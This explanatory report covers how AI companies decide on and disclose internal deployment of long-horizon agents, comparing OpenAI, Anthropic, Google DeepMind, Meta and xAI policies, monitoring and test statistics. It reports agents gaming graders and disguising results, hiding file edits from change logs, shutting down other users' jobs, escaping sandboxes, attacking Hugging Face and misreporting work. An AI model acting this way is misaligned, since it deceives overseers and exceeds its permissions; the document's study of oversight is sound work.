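# Internal deployment of unreleased long-horizon AI agents: how companies decide, and what they disclose

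## Internal deployment, tool access and trajectory records

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI model for practical work, whether or not it ever releases the model to the public. These models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text. A model becomes an agent when it is given tool access, which is permission to act through other software, for example to run code, change files, send messages or reach a network. A long-horizon model is trained to work on a task on its own for hours, days or longer. Staff at the leading developers usually have such agents weeks or months before customers do, and some agents never go on sale. Outsiders therefore depend on what the developer publishes about how the agents behaved, and on any records it kept of their work.

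Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, is a well-documented case of internal deployment. In the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic dates the start of widespread internal use to 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses these dates to derive an internal period of "at least six weeks". The dates are exactly six weeks apart, and a small testing group already had the model during the review. In April, Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

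Mythos Preview had a much larger role inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used it in research, model training, security and the safeguards on other products, sometimes with a person monitoring it closely and sometimes not.

### Why companies use models before releasing them

Part of the reason is that a model exists before it is a product, and staff spend the time in between testing and revising it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) gathered the little public evidence on how long this lasts. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before release, and its speech generator Voice Engine for more than a year. Delaney and colleagues think the interval has since shortened, and cite three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5. That evidence is thin because, as they acknowledge in a note, three weeks is how long METR, an independent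 evaluation organisation, had access to GPT-5, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

Companies also have economic reasons to keep their best models internal. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour an AI company buys, and Stix and colleagues argue that a model able to do their work could eventually earn more inside the company than through sales of access. They add that keeping the model internal also prevents rivals from using it or learning how far ahead the company is. In 2025 these arguments were largely forecasts. Mythos Preview now lends some support to the argument about research labour, since Anthropic put the mean productivity gain among its staff at fourfold, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). It doesn't support the argument about rivals, because Anthropic said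 it withheld the model for security reasons.

### Competing definitions

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues object to the word "exclusively". The strict wording excludes a developer's use of a publicly sold coding model to maintain its own training systems. It also means that Mythos Preview stopped being an internal deployment once outside partners had it, even if Anthropic's own use of it did not change.

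Charnock and colleagues instead define an internally deployed model as one that performs privileged tasks, which are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, model evaluations, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. This definition excludes an unreleased model that staff use only for, say, pure mathematics. They reply that a company is very likely to give any model it keeps to itself some privileged tasks, and they prefer to call the rest "unreleased models".

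Delaney and colleagues give "internal use" a third meaning, which covers every unreleased model and any released model that has enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters inside the company.

| Case | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that writes training code | Included | Included | Included |
| Unreleased model that works only on pure mathematics | Included | Left out | Included |
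| Released model that reviews training code | Left out | Included | Included if its access exceeds what customers get |
| Released model with its filters removed, doing office work | Depends on whether the variant is a separate system | Left out | Included |

The last row has an uncertain entry because Stix and colleagues define a system as a model together with the prompts and databases around it. Under that definition, the same model in a different set-up could count as a different system, available only to its developer. Companies now package models this way. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single model.

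Charnock and colleagues have the better argument about what an agent might do inside a company, since the agent's permissions and the quality of its supervision matter just as much whether or not customers also have the model. Exclusivity matters instead because nobody outside can test a model that only its developer holds.

### One run from start to finish

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training job has slowed down, fix the cause, and report the result only in the team's private chat channel. The model receives this instruction along with a system prompt, which sets the company's standing rules and describes the available tools. The model first writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. It then makes a tool call, a structured request such as "open this log file". Software around the model carries out the request, perhaps after an automatic check or a person's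 approval, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model reasons about the result and makes another call. A long run may repeat this cycle thousands of times.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the window fills, the software typically has the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary alone. If the summary omits an instruction such as "only in the team's private chat channel", the agent may work for two more days without that rule.

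OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour within bounds for longer. OpenAI did not trace the problem to summaries, and the length of the runs alone could also cause it.

The run ends with a final report, often a few paragraphs summarizing days of work. The agent writes the report itself, so it may be wrong or slanted. In one case Anthropic describes, an early version of Mythos Preview obtained an exact answer by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. Checking each action as it happens is not enough either. OpenAI found that every step in a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome the user would never have approved.

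### What a complete transcript would hold

The trajectory of a run is the whole sequence of reasoning, actions and results. The transcript is the stored record of it, and the two can differ. For an outsider to reconstruct what happened in the engineer's example, the transcript would need to contain:

- all prompts, including the system prompt, the user's later messages and any instructions the agent came across in files or web pages
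- the full chain of thought
- every tool call in its exact form, with its output, including errors and blocked requests
- each summary of earlier work, along with the text it replaced
- a timestamp for every step
- the exact model version and the safeguards in force
- the state of the environment, meaning the files, permissions, network rules and running programs, at the start and as they changed
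- monitor alerts, and what people did about them
- the transcripts of any further agents that the first one started.

Companies already process much of this material. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes a system at OpenAI that reads the complete conversation history and all chains of thought from standard internal coding sessions. A company does not necessarily retain everything its monitor reads.

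The model version, the environment and the user's response to alerts are less obvious parts of a trajectory record, but they are important. Nearly all of the significant incidents that Anthropic observed with Mythos Preview inside the company involved earlier versions of the model, so a transcript without a version number could be attributed to the wrong version. Rerunning events requires a record of the environment as well as the text. When OpenAI replayed earlier runs to test new safeguards, the model did not always repeat the unwanted action, partly through chance and partly because OpenAI could not rebuild the original environment perfectly. OpenAI's monitor for long runs can pause a session, and the user can then let it continue if the alarm was false. Without a record of the user's decision, a reader cannot tell whether an alert was a false alarm or a warning that somebody overrode.

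The transcript also has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. Anthropic reports that in one case, an early version of Mythos Preview edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history, a log that an investigator would consult.

Even in a complete and untampered transcript, the chain of thought may not contain all of the model's reasoning. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found a small number of training episodes in which the model was working out how a grader would score it, with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

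### Risks that a release check misses

Many safety policies were designed around checking models before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that this is too late. Pre-release tests suit cars, which mainly endanger people once they are on the road, but a powerful model can do harm while its developer only possesses it or uses it privately. Thieves can take the model, employees can misuse it, and agents can pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly during training. METR accepts that release checks can prevent a good deal of misuse by customers, but objects that companies treated models as safe until release.

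Of these dangers, theft is the least specific to internal models. Delaney and colleagues argue that an internal model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are probably no easier to steal than a public model's, and may be harder. The case for treating internal use separately rests more on access. Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read resources, to create or alter them, and to execute actions. They suggest that an internal agent might have all three permissions for the code and training systems used to build its successors, but conceded in 2025 that there was no public evidence of what access companies gave.

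Anthropic has since supplied some. Its risk update lists six ways in which an internal agent could cause lasting harm:

- doing deliberately poor work across safety research
- undermining particular safety projects
- planting hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use
- corrupting the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently
- running inside the company, persistently and without authorisation.

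Mythos Preview could not manage access controls, but Anthropic judged that it still had the opportunity to perform most of the actions involved, and that access limits alone could not rule out any of the six. The company rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", based on the model's observed behaviour and on monitoring.

Filters may also be weaker inside the company. Developers make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with requests the public version would refuse. Delaney and colleagues think this substantially increases the potential for misuse by insiders. However, the uses Anthropic documents for its helpful-only Mythos Preview are tests, so they do not show that staff rely on such versions for everyday work.

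Mythos Preview provides stronger evidence that the timing of checks matters. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while earlier versions were deployed internally. In one, a researcher asked an agent to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations belonging to every other user. In another, an agent published internal technical material against its user's wishes. Anthropic admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed those versions, because it had difficulty reproducing long sessions on networked computers in its automated tests. A check on the final model before release would have come weeks later and examined a different, better-behaved version.

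Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that time, meaning that its conduct most closely matched the company's intentions, but also thinks it probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Staff trusted it with more access and monitored it less often, so its rare failures could do more damage.

Few outsiders could have noticed any of this. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 found that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments", a line that Stix et al. and Delaney et al. both quote. Outsiders have since gained more access. Charnock et al. point to a 2026 METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin work as assessors inside the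 company.

Internal use is safer than release in one respect, because the company can closely monitor a small group of users and withdraw the model immediately. OpenAI makes this argument for limited internal deployment, and it holds to the extent that the company actually monitors those users.

### Training, internal deployment and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of 18 November 2026, has separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The division is useful because an agent's access and the appropriate safeguards differ across these settings.

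In training and evaluation runs, the developer shapes or measures the model by giving it exercises, usually inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what the model can reach. OpenAI now keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's statement. The change followed the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

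Models deployed internally do real work with fewer restrictions on what they can access. Staff at OpenAI can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. According to IT之家's account of the policy, OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, protections built into the surrounding systems and real-time monitoring. When a model is released externally, the company cannot control how many customers use it or what they intend to do with it, so protection against misuse at scale becomes a central concern.

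One model can be in all of these settings at once. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview while it was still being trained, and some outside pilot users also had early versions. A model already deployed internally can also help train another. OpenAI's researchers have used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. If an incident report gives only the model's name, readers therefore cannot tell what the agent could access at the time. Nor can they assume that a failure rate from sandboxed training runs applies to sessions in which the agent has an employee's access to the company's systems.

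## How companies decide whether a model may be used internally

Moving an agent from a sandbox into an employee's daily work changes what it can damage. Developers differ on whether this step needs a formal decision. OpenAI now requires a safety review for it. Anthropic has described a review of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Google DeepMind has promised reviews for some large deployments. xAI said in 2025 that it had no formal requirements for internal use.

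### OpenAI's review between stages

Under OpenAI's policy statement of 18 November 2026, a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards, and asks whether the safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. A change in access therefore triggers a review, whether or not the model has crossed a capability threshold.

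Before staff can take a model out of the sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitorability, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of OpenAI's statement. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe conduct from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model is more monitorable if it writes out its intention to cheat. Some of the tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing a safety restriction. Others replay records of staff sessions with Codex to measure how the model tends to behave in ordinary work.

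OpenAI also wants certain safeguards in place before the move. It installs the same classifiers that customers get, which automatically filter out help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Staff who use Codex must generally turn on Auto-Review, which flags potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user. After the move, the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools, looking especially for agents that copy data out of the company or send confidential information to unauthorised recipients.

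Monitorability is worth testing at this point because monitoring can lag behind a change of model. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of a generic developer, pieced together from the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found that when a company swaps in a new model, the monitor's rules are still based on the old model's behaviour until somebody updates them. Staff can also receive a model before anyone has built monitors suited to it. OpenAI's tests should catch a model whose reasoning has become harder to follow, but somebody still has to check that the monitor's rules are up to date.

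OpenAI is less definite about who makes the decision. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company, which leaves room for internal deployments that the group never sees. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, has oversight.

OpenAI says it may halt training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short, and in September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the company held the model back because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even where that might be unsafe. These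 faults matter at least as much inside the company, where an agent can reach source code and staff messages. But the announced decision was about release, so it is weak evidence of how strict OpenAI is about internal use.

Companies mostly publish after they have made the internal decision. OpenAI issues a system card when it releases a model, and reviews the alerts from internal deployment before the release. It investigates safeguard failures whether or not they caused harm, and discloses them where it considers that possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure. If staff disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides, according to 日本時事新聞. The group may therefore decide whether to disclose problems with a deployment it advised on.

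### Models that reach the "Critical" level

OpenAI's older rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, base safeguards on a model's capability. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company intends to deploy it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and that Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

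These levels apply to three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the 2025 update, OpenAI placed "Long-range Autonomy" and "Undermining Safeguards" among its research categories instead, because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. A long-horizon agent that worked alone for days and evaded restrictions would therefore not count as Critical unless it also had dangerous capabilities in a tracked category.

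For more than a year, no OpenAI model was at the Critical level, and the rules for developing such models went unused. That changed on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had already begun to monitor all training and evaluation that involved tool use for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. It then extended this monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. A classifier inspects the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

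Under the August rules, teams are also now expected to pause the affected activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system added 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. By November the company was monitoring every internal deployment with tools, so part of its response to Astra applied to other models too.

The Astra case also shows that a framework can lag behind the models it governs. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting its safety rules on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the finding about Astra.

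### Safety cases

A safety review can be anything from a short meeting to months of analysis. Some researchers and companies want something more exacting, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. Its main effect is that developers have to show why a system is safe enough and can't rely on a lack of evidence of danger.

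A safety case depends on the context in which the model will be used. A case for a coding agent in a sandbox would rest largely on the sandbox, and would fail once the agent had an employee's access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts applying a system to certain real-world tasks as deployment, and says that safety cases may also inform decisions about internal deployment. A case for internal use would need to state which tools the agent has, who supervises it, and how quickly they could stop it.

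On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed something similar for one part of development in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

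The proposed evidence covers how the developer trains the model as well as what the model does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists several of the measures. Developers would check training tasks so that a model does not earn rewards for cheating. They would track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which they would block the run. They would also hide the chain of thought from automated graders so that models do not learn to evade monitoring of it, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

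The proposal is also more specific about who decides. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This veto is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, under which the leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case and for any incidents, including in their performance reviews.

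However, OpenAI limited the guidelines to reinforcement learning and expressly excluded internal and external deployment, so the vetoes do not cover the decision to give staff the model. The guidelines do address internal use in one respect. OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating training data or grading other models, and remove its influence. These are among the most consequential internal uses. thezvi doubts that the full proposal would be enough, but thinks it would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

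### Anthropic's policy and the Mythos Preview review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work much like OpenAI's framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies as of that December, quotes version 2.2. Anthropic had to upgrade its protections when a model reached a "Capability Threshold", and the matching "Required Safeguards" set the standard it had to meet. To address models that might act against their developer, Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case", according to the policy text quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025). The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

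Version 3.0 replaced these rules on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's April 2026 page on the policy describes a new structure based on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The Risk Reports set out the company's assessment of the dangers and its safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under version 3.0 would not do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

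Widespread internal use of Claude Mythos Preview began on the day the new policy took effect. The 24-hour review beforehand is the clearest example of an Anthropic check on internal deployment. A small group was already testing the model, and the increase in users triggered the review. The review was too short to include any run lasting more than a day. Significant incidents followed, which shows that passing the review was a poor guarantee against them. They do not prove that the review was careless, because a longer one might have missed them too.

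Anthropic disclosed more about the outcome than about the decision. But outsiders could read the system card and risk assessment only after weeks of internal use, too late to influence that decision.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. METR lists levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. The last two are directly relevant to agents used inside the company. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company prepares a response plan, which one or more governance bodies approve. In the wording that *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* quotes, these are bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. An outsider cannot tell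 from this wording which council would decide on a given model, or what would happen if the councils disagreed.

Google DeepMind previously reviewed safety cases before external launches. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it said it would extend these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its advanced capability levels for machine learning research. This explicit commitment is narrower than OpenAI's because it depends on both the model's capability and the scale of the deployment.

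Under Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, the company assesses whether a model would uniquely enable people to carry out one of its threat scenarios. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. This commitment applies before release, so it could protect against some dangers of internal use. But the scenarios cover only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so they leave out an agent that deletes colleagues' work or quietly undermines safety research.

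xAI's Risk Management Framework does cover loss of control, alongside malicious use. It describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which is a statement of possible practice and commits xAI to little. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. A rule that applies only at deployment protects against an internal agent only if the company counts its own use as deployment.

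### What companies reported in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked companies directly about internal use. By July 2025, three had answered. xAI chose "No formal risk management requirements for internal deployments". The only safeguard it selected was logging all model inputs and outputs and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, reported formal requirements that were less strict than those for release, and said it analysed all internal interactions for abnormal activity and monitored outputs live. Nobody outside the companies had confirmed these answers, so Zhipu's longer list may reflect a better system or just a more generous account of its practices.

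OpenAI chose none of the options on testing. It referred to its Preparedness Framework and said that Critical models would need extra safeguards during development. It gave the same answer in a later round that year, which the Future of Life Institute published with columns for OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta. At least one company in that round said that outside evaluators had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment.

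OpenAI's position has changed most clearly since then. In 2025, its stated extra requirements depended on a capability level that none of its models had reached. Its review now covers any frontier model that leaves the sandbox, and monitoring of tool use is mandatory. California's SB 53 also now requires frontier developers, including xAI, to assess and report catastrophic risks from internal use.

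The table compares the five companies. The entries for Meta and xAI describe their policies as of December 2025, and xAI's entry also includes its survey answers from July 2025.

| Company | What triggers a review | Evidence | Who decides | Possible outcomes | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Moving from the sandbox to staff use; separately, "Critical" capability | Alignment and monitorability tests, replayed Codex sessions | Safety Advisory Group may review, board committee oversees; leadership decides on "Critical" safeguards | Advance, wait for more safety work, halt training | System card at release, selected incidents |
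| Anthropic | Widespread internal use, in the case of Mythos Preview | 24-hour review of behaviour | Under the 2025 policy, board and Trust involved in high-risk cases | Mythos Preview went into wide use | System card, risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds; large-scale internal use at advanced research levels | Capability tests, safety case | One or more of several councils | Approval of a response plan | Framework |
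| Meta | Critical risk in cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons | Assessment against threat scenarios | Not specified for internal use | Stop development if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Framework |
| xAI | No formal requirement for internal use | Logs kept for at least 30 days | Not specified for internal use | Conditions for halting deployment only | Framework, survey answers |

### The developer as judge of its own model

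All five companies set their own thresholds, run their own tests and judge the results themselves, but a failure can also harm outsiders. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares a failure during internal use to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. He had in mind the July attack on Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's decisions about the models that broke into its systems.

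A developer can also change a threshold that becomes inconvenient. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates, which is reasonable because the first versions were based on guesses about models that did not yet exist. But Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause just as it was starting to use its most capable model. Although the timing does not show that one caused the other, it does show that a voluntary threshold gives outsiders little protection when they need it most.

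The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also found no person or team named in published frameworks as having authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model deployed internally. They found a named role that can approve temporary use before an audit is complete, but none responsible for withdrawing the model afterwards. Someone inside a company may hold that responsibility without disclosing it, as Help Net Security points out, but an outsider cannot check whether that person is independent enough to use it. OpenAI's later proposal on vetoes would fill part of this gap for training runs.

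One of several answers from the companies and their defenders is that outside approval would be too slow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, and notes that full audits of a model may be infeasible while its developer is still changing it rapidly. An outside panel that took two months to approve each version would often be judging one that staff had already replaced. This is a strong argument for letting the company make the first decision and giving it the power to stop an agent immediately, but a much weaker argument against outsiders checking the company's reasons afterwards.

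Developers also know their systems best. They have the training data, the earlier versions and the engineers who built the monitors. Sharing all of this with outsiders creates security risks. But OpenAI has acknowledged that inside knowledge has limits. When it announced its embedded assessors in November, it said their access would help uncover failures "we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

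Board oversight is the most formal check, and at OpenAI it has some force. When the company made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, it gave the committee the power to delay releases until they met safety criteria, according to *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch report by Tweakers. For internal deployment, however, the November statement says only that the committee oversees determinations. A board committee also depends on what managers tell it, unless it has its own source of information.

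Gomez and colleagues propose using internal auditors to give directors evidence that has not passed through the managers in charge of the model. Internal auditors, common in banks and listed companies, examine a firm's controls and report directly to the board. In an AI company, they could check who approved an internal deployment, whether the monitoring worked, and whether managers had overridden a safeguard. Gomez and colleagues argue that audits of decision-making stay valid longer than tests of a model, which go out of date as the model and the methods of attacking it change. These audits also cost less and interfere less with the engineers. However, the auditors would still be on the company's payroll in some form, and Gomez and colleagues warn that independence is difficult in fast-moving firms led by their founders.

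Finally, companies point to occasions when they acted against their commercial interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does this but says that at other times it does not. OpenAI can cite its September pause in training and evaluation, as well as GPT-6.1 Astra. These costly decisions count against the view that internal reviews always approve whatever the company has built.

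David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for Astra, is more critical of the process. He resigned in the autumn of 2026. In his resignation essay, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and blames culture more than particular rules. California's attorney general makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he says show a loss of control. OpenAI may yet rebut that claim in court. Robinson's criticism is harder to dismiss because of his job, but his inside experience is of one company, and outsiders cannot test his judgement.

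OpenAI has identified a problem with leaving every developer to set its own standard. In an essay of 30 November 2026, it said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable rules, and that its September pause had really hurt its competitive position. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposed remedy, which is a set of shared capability thresholds that a developer could pass only by showing that it had sufficient safeguards in place. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Common thresholds would make it harder for a company to relax its own under pressure. They would not settle who runs the tests, and a company that tested its own models could still approve one that an outside evaluator would have rejected.

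## What tests before internal deployment can show about long runs

Tests before internal deployment are useful only if their results hold for the work that staff will give the model, which is difficult to ensure when that work takes much longer than the tests. During limited internal use of a long-running model in 2026, OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not caught. It warned that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss unwanted actions by more persistent models.

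### How a model can pass short tests and fail in long use

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action, such as using a password without permission. If the chance is constant and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one unwanted action in n steps is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000, even though the chance at each step is the same.

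Short tests can still reveal this kind of risk. A suite of 500 runs of 100 steps each contains 50,000 steps, so at this rate a developer should expect about five failures and has less than a 1% chance of seeing none. The developer could then use the short runs to calculate the risk for longer ones.

That calculation fails if the chance of misbehavior changes during a run. If the agent never misbehaves in its first 1,000 steps, a suite of 100-step runs will detect no misbehavior, however many runs the developer adds. The table compares three patterns. In the last, the chance rises in proportion to the number of steps taken and reaches 1 in 10,000 at step 10,000.

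| Chance of an unwanted action at each step | Failures expected in 500 runs of 100 steps | Chance of failure in one run of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 63% |
| Zero up to step 1,000, then 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 59% |
| Rising steadily to 1 in 10,000 | 0.025 | 39% |

OpenAI's experience suggests that an agent often becomes more likely to break a rule as a run goes on. Its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so an agent that follows a rule at step 50 may no longer follow it at step 5,000. Persistence also raises the risk. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying. It once found a way out of its sandbox after an hour, which a ten-minute test would have missed.

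The choice of tasks also affects what these tests can show. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents have to find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the attack. A test suite containing only tasks that agents can solve would leave out the conditions that contributed most to this behaviour.

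Steps in a run also depend on each other. An agent that has started to work around a restriction may take twenty unwanted actions in a row. If the average rate stayed at 1 in 10,000 but the actions always came in groups of twenty, only about 5% of 10,000-step runs would contain any. They would also be harder to find, because the suite of 500 short runs would have a 78% chance of showing none.

In July, even separate runs were not independent, because agents that should have been working alone shared their discoveries. One agent's success made it easier for others to succeed, so a developer who treated those runs as independent observations would have overestimated how much evidence they provided.

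### Fixed alignment suites

A fixed alignment suite gives every new model the same scenarios and scores the responses by the same rules, so the developer can compare a model with its predecessor. A scenario might give an agent a task, a limit on what it may do, and an easy way to finish by ignoring the limit. Short scenarios are also easy to repeat. If a model misreports its work in one short task out of 20, a suite of 500 should reveal about 25 cases.

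These suites are much worse at catching failures that are rare or unforeseen, or that appear late in a run. OpenAI concluded from its experience with a long-running model that no fixed suite can anticipate every behaviour. A suite can also become less informative if the developer trains models to do well on its scenarios, because a better score may then mean only that the model has learned those scenarios.

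OpenAI has asked Transluce, one of its new outside assessors, to look for gaps in its alignment evaluations and ways to improve them, ITPro reported in November. The reports are still to come.

### Longer simulated tasks

Developers can also run tests that are as long as the work the agent will do. Suppose a developer can run 50,000 steps in total and divides them into five runs of 10,000 instead of 500 runs of 100. If unwanted actions begin only after step 1,000, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 steps, the five long runs have a 99% chance of showing at least one, while the short runs would all end too early to show any. But five runs can cover at most five tasks.

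Evaluators can use simulations to see, without harming anyone, whether an agent would carry out an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute used them to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services that it depends on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Astra was more likely to make unauthorised attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. A difference that large can be detected with relatively few runs. However, the institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figures are a better guide to the model's tendencies than to the risk when staff use it with the classifiers on.

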